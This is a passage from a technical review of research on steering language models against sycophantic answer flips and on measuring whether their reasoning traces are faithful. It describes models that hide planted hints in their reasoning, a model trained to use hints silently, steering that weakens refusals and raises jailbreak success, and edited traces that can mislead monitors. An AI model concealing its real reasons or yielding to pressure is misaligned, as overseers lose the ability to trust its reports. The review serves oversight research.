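Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons in each model that most influence its response to pressure and the 50 that most influence its response to evidence. The two sets shared 38% to 90% of their neurons, depending on the model and dataset, while two random sets would share less than 0.03%. To test whether the influential neurons affect the model's answers, the researchers copied their activations from a run with pressure or evidence into a run without it. On PopQA, copying the activations of the top 5,000 neurons reproduced 63% to 85% of the shift between the right and wrong answers.

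The researchers also computed a steering direction for each behavior. The directions were broadly similar (average cosine similarity of 0.40 to 0.84), so steering against yielding would tend to reduce updating too.

This similarity may overstate how much the behaviors have in common. Both directions come from comparing the model's activations after a second message with its activations without one. They therefore share any change that a second message causes regardless of its content, which makes them look more alike. Using a neutral follow-up as the baseline, such as "Please state your final answer", would remove this shared part.

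### Orthogonalized steering

If two directions overlap, one can subtract the overlap before steering. With y for the yielding direction and u for the updating direction, the part of y that lies along u is its projection:

proj(y onto u) = [(y · u) / (u · u)] u

The dot product y · u multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. The orthogonalized direction is what remains:

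y⊥ = y − proj(y onto u)

For example, if y = (4, 3) and u = (5, 0), then y · u = 20 and u · u = 25, so the projection of y onto u is 0.8 × (5, 0) = (4, 0), and y⊥ = (0, 3). Steering along y also moves the activations along u, but steering along y⊥ doesn't.

Ma and colleagues orthogonalized u against y in the same way, which gives (1.8, −2.4) in this example. Each new vector is perpendicular to the other original vector, but the two new vectors are not perpendicular to each other, so they can still interfere when used together.

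The researchers tried 36 settings, covering four models, three places to steer and three objectives. They called a setting selective if it improved both updating scores without increasing yielding. Orthogonalizing raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10. In the best setting for Llama-3.1, it reduced yielding by 9.4 points and raised the updating scores by 4.5 and 1.5. But Llama-3.1's selective settings fell from two to one, and Gemma's best result came without orthogonalizing.

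The improvement from 5 to 10 selective settings is weak evidence. Eight settings became selective and three stopped being selective, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time, even if the settings were independent. The test used only 120 questions, all from TruthfulQA, so one question changes a rate by 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points. In seven of the ten selective settings, at least one of the two updating gains comes from a single question.

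In this test, the researchers also scored the probabilities of fixed answer options instead of having the models write anything, and they steered only at the answer tokens. The result is therefore weak evidence about steering a model through a long trace.

Removing the geometric overlap may not remove the side effect, because later layers transform the steered activations in complicated ways. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered one behavior and measured another in 1,176 combinations of model, depth and behavior pair. The correlation between cosine similarity and the effect on the second behavior was only 0.29, and it dropped to 0.04 between their absolute values.

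*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) found that cosine similarity and its variants explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that side effects aren't always symmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is the same in both cases, so it can't predict both effects.

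### Four groups to test

| Group | What to count |
|---|---|
| Target questions, where the model sometimes flips in either direction | Harmful flips prevented and useful corrections lost |
| Questions where the model never flipped | Right answers that become wrong |
| Unrelated tasks, some with long working | Accuracy and unfinished responses |
| Harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them | Harmful requests answered and harmless ones refused |

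The target questions need a new run without the intervention, for comparison. Suppose the model flips on a question in 30% of runs, and the question is in the test because the model flipped on it once. The model has a 70% chance of not flipping in the next run, so an intervention that does nothing would seem to prevent 70% of flips.

The second group matters because it is large. Suppose an intervention prevents 24 of the 40 harmful flips in the earlier example and loses only 18 of the 60 corrections, for a gain of 6 right answers. Of the 900 questions that didn't flip, say 700 had right answers. If the intervention turns 1% of those wrong, it loses 7 right answers, more than the 6 it gained. A question should count as "never flipped" only if it doesn't flip in several runs, since a question that flips 10% of the time has a 66% chance of not flipping in four runs.

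### Damage to unrelated abilities

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three small instruction-tuned models to remove refusals, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, and measured the effects across 18 datasets. Reasoning scores drifted by less than 2 points on average. Scores for social behavior (such as agreeing with users uncritically) and for moral and political judgments drifted by more than 10 points in Llama-3.1-8B and about 5 in the other two models. The largest drop in social behavior was 76%. Average drift is calculated from squared changes, so improvements count too.

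Raj tried to keep steering from lowering accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks by more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 points. For four models and seven behaviors, he chose the steering strength with the largest effect whose estimated loss, allowing for sampling error, stayed within the limit. He then froze the settings and tested them on new questions.

With a limit of 1 point, 32 of the 56 choices were not to steer. Of the other 24, only 9 (37.5%) still changed the behavior and stayed within the limit on the test questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 (72.7%) met both conditions, and with 5 points, 43 of 56 (76.8%) did. The average effect on behavior was nearly the same on validation and test questions. Most of the failures at the 1-point limit came from the capability benchmarks.

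Results were worse on the benchmarks that Raj hadn't protected. With the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.2 points. This test had only 64 questions, and just 14 of the 56 individual confidence intervals excluded zero, but an average fall that large is still concerning.

It seems to conflict with the stable reasoning scores that Siu and colleagues found. One likely reason is that they discarded settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much, and removing this filter often more than doubled the drift. Another is that their main reasoning tests were multiple-choice, while GSM8K requires several steps of written working. An error in one step can make the final answer wrong, so steering that barely affects a single choice could still cause errors in a long solution. Tests of anti-flip steering should therefore include unrelated problems that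 need a long trace.

Unfinished responses should count as failures. In Raj's tests of open-ended writing, 12 of 288 comparisons included a Llama 3.1 response that hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens, and Raj excluded these comparisons before scoring. Excluding unfinished responses from a reasoning model would make steering that causes loops look better than it is.

### Changes in behavior and refusals

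Accuracy benchmarks miss many changes in how a model responds. Ong and colleagues steered each of three models toward about 50 behaviors and had a judge model score the responses on 67 behaviors. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviors showed a side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per steered behavior. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 points for random directions.

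Most of the variation was along a single range, from elaborate responses to terse ones. A direction that makes a model stop reasoning sooner might also make its responses terser, so it is worth checking whether the visible explanations get shorter or leave out caveats.

Steering can weaken refusals even when it has nothing to do with safety, so refusals need a separate test. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built one direction to make models more compliant with harmless requests and another to make them write in JSON, a structured data format. Both worked as intended, but they also made the models answer harmful requests more often. On 400 harmful requests, the compliance direction raised the share that Llama-3-8B answered from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON direction raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama-2-7B.

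Attacks that rewrite the request made the problem worse. One such attack succeeded against Llama-2-7B 77% of the time without steering, but 88.75% with JSON steering and 95% with compliance steering.

Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens, when the model usually begins to refuse or comply. An anti-flip method that starts steering only after the model proposes an answer would avoid those tokens in the trace, but it might still affect the opening of the visible reply. Gating can also limit the damage, as in *REACT*, though Siu and colleagues found that it reduced side effects without eliminating them. The section on faithfulness covers whether the trace still accurately explains the answer.

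### How many questions a test needs

The most efficient comparison runs the model on the same questions with and without the intervention. Only questions where one run is right and the other wrong affect the result. If d is the share of such questions and n the number of questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is approximately

√(d / n)

This follows from scoring each question +1 if the intervention fixes it, −1 if it breaks it and 0 otherwise. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error.

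With d = 10% and 500 questions, the standard error is 1.4 points and the margin is about 2.8 points. Narrowing the margin to 1 point takes about 3,800 questions. Comparing two separate sets of questions would take more. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than the usual unpaired formula across 40 pairs of models.

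A true effect equal to the margin has only about a 50% chance of reaching significance. For an 80% chance, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.80. The smallest effect that 500 questions can reliably detect is then about 4 points, and detecting a 1-point effect requires about 7,900 questions.

Very small test sets can't reliably show small differences. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) notes that an exact paired test needs at least six changes, all in the same direction, to reach significance. With 60 questions, the number in two years of AIME, that is a difference of 10 percentage points. Running each problem eight times reduces sampling noise, but the results still depend on the same 60 problems.

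To show that an intervention does no harm, the whole confidence interval for the change in accuracy must stay within the permitted loss, which is a stricter test than failing to detect harm. Raj used this rule. Suppose steering has no average effect on any of his three benchmarks, but changes whether the answer is right on 3% of questions. With his test sets of 1,172 to 1,500 questions, it would pass a 1-point limit on all three only about one time in five. Some of his failures at that limit may therefore be due to too few questions, as he acknowledges, and a 1-point limit calls for larger test sets.

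The intervention that gained 6 right answers per 1,000 questions fixed 24 answers and broke 18. With 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 13 answers either way, so the gain could easily be due to chance. An 80% chance of detecting a gain this small would require about 9,200 questions, even if the intervention broke nothing else.

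## Measuring faithfulness after an intervention

An intervention can make the trace a worse guide to why the model gave its answer without reducing accuracy. This is harder to check than accuracy because "faithfulness" covers several properties, and an intervention can improve one while damaging another.

### Agreement, dependence and disclosure

Given a prompt x, a model produces a trace z and an answer a. The answer *agrees* with the trace if it matches the conclusion stated in z. It *depends* on the trace if different reasoning would have led to a different answer, so that P(a | x, z) changes when z does. The trace *discloses* an influence if it mentions a part of x that affected the answer.

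Suppose a user asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, and adds that they are fairly sure it's 20. The model correctly works out 19 in its trace, never mentioning the user's remark, but then answers 20. A program that accepts a response only if its trace and answer agree would reject this one and generate another. This time, the model multiplies five digits by four bits in its trace, gets 20, and gives that as its answer.

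| | Rejected response | Accepted response |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | No (19 and 20) | Yes (20 and 20) |
| Dependence | The model answers 20 whatever the trace concludes | The model still answers 20 if the program deletes the multiplication |
| Disclosure | No mention of the user's remark | No mention of the user's remark |

The mismatch rate has fallen, but the user's remark still determines the answer and the trace still doesn't show this. The accepted response is arguably worse than the first, because a reader of the first could see that something outside the trace had decided the answer.

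In real models too, whether a trace influences the answer is separate from whether it discloses the use of a hint. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. They measured the probability of that answer after each step of the trace. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, traces that didn't disclose the use of the hint still moved the model toward the hinted answer. In QwQ-32B on GPQA, the hinted answer was already probable before the trace began and stayed that way, so the trace had little influence even when it disclosed the use of the hint. These results are averages, so individual traces may differ.

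### A test for each property

Each test needs a run with the intervention and one without it, on the same questions.

| Property | Test | Figures to report |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Compare the trace's conclusion with the answer | Mismatch rate, and the share of traces with no clear conclusion |
| Dependence | Alter, cut short or remove steps and let the model answer | Share of answers that change as the edited reasoning implies |
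| Disclosure | Plant a hint that points to a wrong option | Share of answers that move to the hint, and how many of those traces admit it |

A judge can check agreement by comparing the two letters, as in the two-by-two classification. The share of unclear traces matters because an intervention that makes traces vaguer will lower the mismatch rate without fixing anything.

The dependence test dates to 2023, when Lanham and colleagues truncated and paraphrased the traces of Claude models and added mistakes to them, as *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts. The result depends a lot on which steps are edited. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) scored each step's causal contribution and found that only a small subset drove the model's predictions. Removing random steps will therefore usually show no effect, even in a model that relies heavily on a few of them.

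An unchanged answer can also be a good sign. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, reversed the first step of GPT-4o's reasoning and counted an unchanged answer as a violation. In one case, the new first step denied that humans cause global warming, and the model's final answer was nearly the same as before. By Khanzadeh's account, the model often detects the contradiction and reverts to its prior knowledge. If the trace includes that correction, it still explains the answer. The reported violation rates, 96% for science and 20% for math, come from an audit of only 30 traces, and they count both these corrections and cases where the model disregarded the trace.

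A related objection is that a capable model may not need the trace for an easy question. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), whose title refers to this objection, examined whether earlier findings on dependence hold across models. Dependence tests are most informative on questions the model can't answer without reasoning. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues erase the information in a step from the model's weights, without editing the text, and check whether the model's prediction changes.

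### Planting a hint

In the best-known hint test, from 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 hints in several forms, including a professor's opinion, fake metadata and a claim of unauthorized access to the answer. When a hint had affected the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission.

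Some of these cases are answer flips. After training that rewarded the models for picking hinted wrong answers, one trace about cancer risk switched abruptly from the correct option to the hinted one without justification. An intervention that hid this switch would remove the only visible sign of the hint.

The disclosure rate alone can mislead when an intervention also changes how often the model uses the hint. Take these invented results for 100 questions:

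| | No intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that move to the hinted option | 40 | 10 |
| Traces among these that admit it | 10 | 1 |
| Disclosure rate | 25% | 10% |
| Hidden uses per 100 questions | 30 | 9 |

The disclosure rate has fallen by more than half, but a reader is now much less likely to see an answer that was determined by a hidden hint. The report should include both figures and define "admit", because Lewis-Lim and colleagues required a statement in the trace that the model used the hint, while other researchers accept any mention of it.

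A faithfulness test is worth checking on a model known to hide its reasons. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to use hints silently. It scored 98% with hints and 38% without them, and never mentioned one. A test that rates this model as open about its reasons has failed to detect the hiding.

Hint tests cover only the influences the experimenter plants. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a 2024 forum post, points out that so many things may influence an answer that no explanation of reasonable length could list them all. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead the model to look harder for reasons for one option, and those reasons might then decide the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues used pairs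 of reversed questions, which usefully complement hint tests because they reveal a hidden lean towards yes or no without a planted hint.

### Altered steps and altered conclusions

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough test of dependence in reasoning models in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*. "Thinking draft" is their term for a trace. Their framework assesses the reasoning inside the trace separately from the step from trace to answer. They applied it to six open-weight models, using 198 questions from GPQA-Diamond and 88 factual questions from MMLU.

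For the first part, they insert a false step near the start, middle or end of the trace. One kind of step restates the answer options with the labels shifted, so that option A becomes B. Another corrupts the text of the option the model originally chose. The model then continues, and a judge checks whether it corrected the false step or accepted it. A model that corrects the step should keep its original conclusion. One that accepts the shifted labels should shift its conclusion to match, and one that accepts the corrupted text should choose a different option. Anything else counts as unfaithful, such as accepting the new labels without comment but still concluding A. This scoring avoids Khanzadeh's problem, because an open correction counts in the model's favor.

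The second part changes the conclusion at the end of the trace. A "direct" change only states a different answer, while a "plausible" one also argues for it. The model then answers either immediately or normally, which usually includes some explanation first. *Consistency* is the share of answers that match the changed conclusion, averaged over both ways of answering. *Reliance* is the share of cases where the normal and immediate answers are the same.

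| Model | Inserted steps, GPQA | Reliance, GPQA | Consistency, GPQA | Consistency, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.5% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 78.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.1% | 68.2% | 43.5% | 57.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 55.0% | 71.2% | 46.4% | 64.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.8% | 67.1% | 40.8% | 81.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 58.1% | 83.8% | 19.5% | 13.4% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 55.9% | 66.8% | 29.9% | 49.6% |

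For these figures, the tested models continued traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Results on the models' own traces were broadly similar for inserted steps, but less so for consistency.

The name "reliance" is misleading. QwQ has the highest reliance on GPQA and the lowest consistency, which would be strange if the trace determined its answers. But the model sees the question in both conditions, so it can give the same answer twice while ignoring the trace. High reliance shows only that the explanation in the visible reply didn't change the answer.

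Low reliance is more informative. In one example, QwQ received a trace about the percentage of Tunisians in a category that ended on B (39%). It answered B when it had to answer immediately, but when it could explain first, it argued that 39% or higher didn't fit the data and answered A. This is direct evidence that text written between the trace and the answer can produce a mismatch, which is one possible explanation for the mismatches Li and colleagues found under pressure.

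Immediate answering raised consistency in 11 of 12 comparisons on GPQA, sometimes by a lot (from 23% to 77% for the 7B model with direct changes), but in only 6 of 12 on MMLU. A prompt that asks for the answer first may therefore improve agreement on hard questions, but these results don't show the same for easy ones.

Low consistency can also be desirable. A model is right to ignore an unsupported "the correct answer is D" after a sound derivation of C, and Xiong, Qi and colleagues accept that breaking with the trace sometimes improves accuracy. Skywork-OR1, which is the distilled 32-billion-parameter model after further reinforcement learning, scored lower on consistency than the distilled model, by 10.9 points on GPQA and 32.1 points on MMLU. It could depend less on the trace or be better at resisting planted errors. An intervention that prevents harmful flips should also lower consistency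 with unsupported conclusions, so this score can't be the only measure of dependence on the trace.

Inserted steps had more effect when they were phrased as backtracking. With shifted labels on GPQA, QwQ responded faithfully to 40.4% of steps phrased as ordinary reasoning and 68.8% of those phrased as a reconsideration. If these models use backtracking to take in changes to the trace, suppressing it could make their conclusions depend less on the trace. Repeating the test with backtracking suppressed would check this guess.

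### Answers that precede the trace

*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a revision of *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looks for the answer in the model's activations before the trace starts. It uses five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These are ordinary chat models told to think step by step, not reasoning models. Each question has two possible answers.

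A difference-in-means direction was computed at the last token before the trace, between questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it answered "no". New questions were scored by how closely their activations pointed along this direction. The AUROC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was at least 0.98 for every model on anachronisms and on social judgments, 0.81 to 0.96 on whether a sentence about sports is plausible, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction.

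Cox and colleagues attribute the lower score on logic to models working out those answers during the trace. This explanation fits Gemma 2 9B, whose accuracy on logic rose from 65.4% to 89.6% with a trace, but it fits Gemma 2 2B poorly, because that model had the lowest AUC of the five even though the trace didn't improve its accuracy on logic (62.4% without, 62.2% with).

A high AUC doesn't prove that the model's answer is already determined. If the activations represent the correct answer and the model is usually correct, they will predict its answer whether or not the trace matters. So the researchers also steered the model along the direction as it wrote, toward the answer it hadn't originally given. This flipped more than half of the initially correct answers. Random perpendicular vectors of the same length also had a substantial effect, which leveled off near 50%, as expected from guessing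 between two options. The evidence that the direction itself influences the answer is therefore the difference between its effect and that of the random vectors, which was clearest in the two largest models.

The steered models' responses are the most relevant part for preventing flips. In one response, Gemma 2 2B correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. Cox and colleagues call this non-entailment, because the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. In another, Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed the question's premise that Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament to "Ada finished above Mel" and concluded that Ada came first. They call this confabulation, because a false premise makes the wrong answer look justified.

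In a random sample of 200 flipped responses, the judge, GPT-5-mini, labelled 40 as non-entailment, 47 as confabulation and 108 as both. It labelled the other 5 sound, presumably by mistake. Responses with both faults became more common as steering got stronger, so many of them may just reflect damaged reasoning. When the judge classified the same responses again, 81.5% of the labels stayed the same.

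A test for mismatches between trace and answer could catch the limes example but not the golfers example, where the two agree. At least one premise was false in 155 of the 200 responses, so anyone who steers a model toward keeping an answer should check the facts in its traces as well as the conclusions.

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* gives similar results for three model families. Steering along a direction that represents whether an option is correct made the models invent a trace supporting that option. This after-the-fact reasoning was less common on questions that need step-by-step math.

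These two results may not hold for reasoning models. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, the AUC was much lower on every task except anachronisms, and steering flipped hardly more answers than random vectors did. Steering didn't work even on anachronisms, where the AUC was above 0.9, so being able to predict an answer doesn't mean that steering can control it.

### Steering toward disclosure

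Steering can make traces less faithful, so researchers have also tried using it to make them more faithful. *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (2026) reports recovering up to 46% of monitorability with "collateral effects below 5%". Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that the 46% covers only traces that were unfaithful to begin with, and that the collateral effects are traces that got worse. Neither figure measures accuracy. If 50 of 100 traces hide a hint, recovering 46% of them and losing 5% of the others would raise the share of traces that disclose the hint by about 21 percentage points.

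Nguyen and colleagues tested whether this kind of steering works more widely. They planted hints toward wrong options, computed a difference-in-means direction between traces that mentioned the hint and traces that ignored it, and added that direction at every generated token. This steering reliably increased mentions of the hint only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models.

| Gemma-3 12B | Mentions the hint | Chooses the hinted option | Hides the hint, when it chooses that option |
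|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, professor's opinion | 62% → 89% | 32% → 35% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA, four kinds of hint | 47% → 54% | 71% → 70% | 48% → 42% |

On MMLU, steering reduced the cases where the model used the hint without mentioning it from about 10 to 2 per 100 questions. The model still followed the hint as often as before, but it mentioned the hint more often.

Steering seems to have made the model mention the hint more often whether or not it followed the hint. The MMLU figures imply that mentions rose from about 59% to 86% among traces that did not choose the hinted option, and from 69% to 95% among those that did. Steering therefore may not have made the model better at reporting what influenced it. The extra mentions are still useful to someone looking for hidden hints, but a mention is weak evidence that the hint affected the answer.

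Accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. The largest fall was 7 points, for Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, where disclosure also improved most. That is about 10 answers, since each test had 129 to 165 questions. The model's stable accuracy on GPQA isn't very reassuring, because the hints had already cut it to between 8% and 15%, so it couldn't fall much further.

Looping or incoherent traces became 2 to 3 points more common on average. The researchers had kept only questions where the unsteered trace was sound, so this selection could explain some of the rise.

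The researchers' net counts also show that counting only improvements can make steering look more effective than it is. With a hint that appeared to reveal how a grader worked, 15% of Gemma-3 12B's traces on GPQA started mentioning the hint under steering and 15% stopped, so there was no net improvement. One small judge model, GPT-5-nano, produced all of the labels, and the researchers didn't check them against human labels.

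### What an edited trace is still evidence of

People read traces partly to find out what a model is doing, and interventions change what they can infer. If a program inserts "I should keep my answer unless I find an error" into a trace, that sentence doesn't show that the model was being careful. The model still writes the text that follows, but that text shows only how the model continues from the inserted words.

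| Intervention | What a reader can no longer assume |
|---|---|
| Inserted or replaced text | That every sentence came from the model |
| Deleted text | That a doubt or hint missing from the trace never appeared |
| Word suppression | That few instances of "Wait" mean little hesitation |
| Resampling | That the text is typical of what the model would write |
| Activation steering | That the unsteered model would have reasoned this way |
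| Replaced answer | That the model itself would have given this answer |

Activation steering leaves no mark in the text, and resampling is easy to overlook because the model writes every word. If a program draws ten versions of a sentence and keeps the only one that doesn't mention the user's opinion, the trace looks free of influence only because the program discarded the other nine.

This also matters in deployment, where *Steering models by editing their chain of thought*, a forum post comparing insertion and resampling, recommends trying random insertions as a simple baseline. Anyone who does this should record the original text up to the edit, everything the program deleted or rejected, and the edit and its position. For steering, the record should include the vector, layer, strength and tokens affected, and for a gate, its score. Anyone monitoring the traces should see inserted text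 clearly marked.

It also helps to continue the original trace without the edit and store the result. In the binary-digits example, the record might show that after the model wrote "Wait, each base-16 digit stands for four binary digits", the program inserted a request to find the error in the first calculation. The edited version ended on 19 and the unedited one on 20. Without the unedited version, a reader would see the model doubt itself and recover, and would overestimate how well it does alone.

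If running every request both with and without edits takes too much computation, a random sample of requests can be run without edits in the background. A sample of about 300 traces gives a 95% chance of including at least one with a problem that affects 1% of traces. The hint and dependence tests should also be run without edits, since results with edits reflect both the model and the editing program.

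### When an edit could raise faithfulness

There is a good case that some interventions make traces more faithful. Suppose a model derives the right answer in its trace but switches to another because the user insists. The trace then doesn't explain the answer. If an intervention weakens the user's influence so that the derivation determines the answer, the same trace does explain it. This argument holds even if the intervention changes the model's natural behavior. Copying the answer from the trace would guarantee that the output depends on the trace, but this repair failed for Li and colleagues because pressure had already corrupted many of the traces.

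Yamaguchi's contrastive decoding provides some support, since it made answers depend more on the trace. But the evidence came from traces that belonged to other questions, so it shows greater dependence on bad traces. Depending more on the trace is an improvement only if the model follows sound reasoning and still resists unsupported claims.

To tell these apart, an experiment would change different parts of the input separately and measure the response with and without the intervention. These invented results would support the case:

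| Change | Desired response | No intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter a premise the answer needs, in both the question and the trace | Answer changes to match | 50% | 75% |
| Add an unsupported conclusion to the trace | Answer stays the same | 70% | 75% |
| Add a hint toward a wrong option | Answer stays the same | 60% | 85% |
| Same hint, counting only hidden uses | Fewer | 30% | 8% |

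The first row also changes the question, so the model has no reason to correct the new premise. A model that had only become less likely to change its answer would do better in the second and third rows but worse in the first. A model that always followed its trace would do better in the first row but worse in the second. The gains would also have to exceed those from a neutral edit of the same size, measured with the paired tests and sample sizes needed for accuracy.

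No published experiment on preventing answer flips appears to have measured all of this. Nguyen and colleagues come closest on disclosure, but the hint still influenced the answer after their steering. An experiment on a reasoning model under user pressure would be most likely to settle the matter if the intervention reduced both the number of answers that followed the user and the number that did so without saying why. The model would also still have to change its answer when a premise changed.
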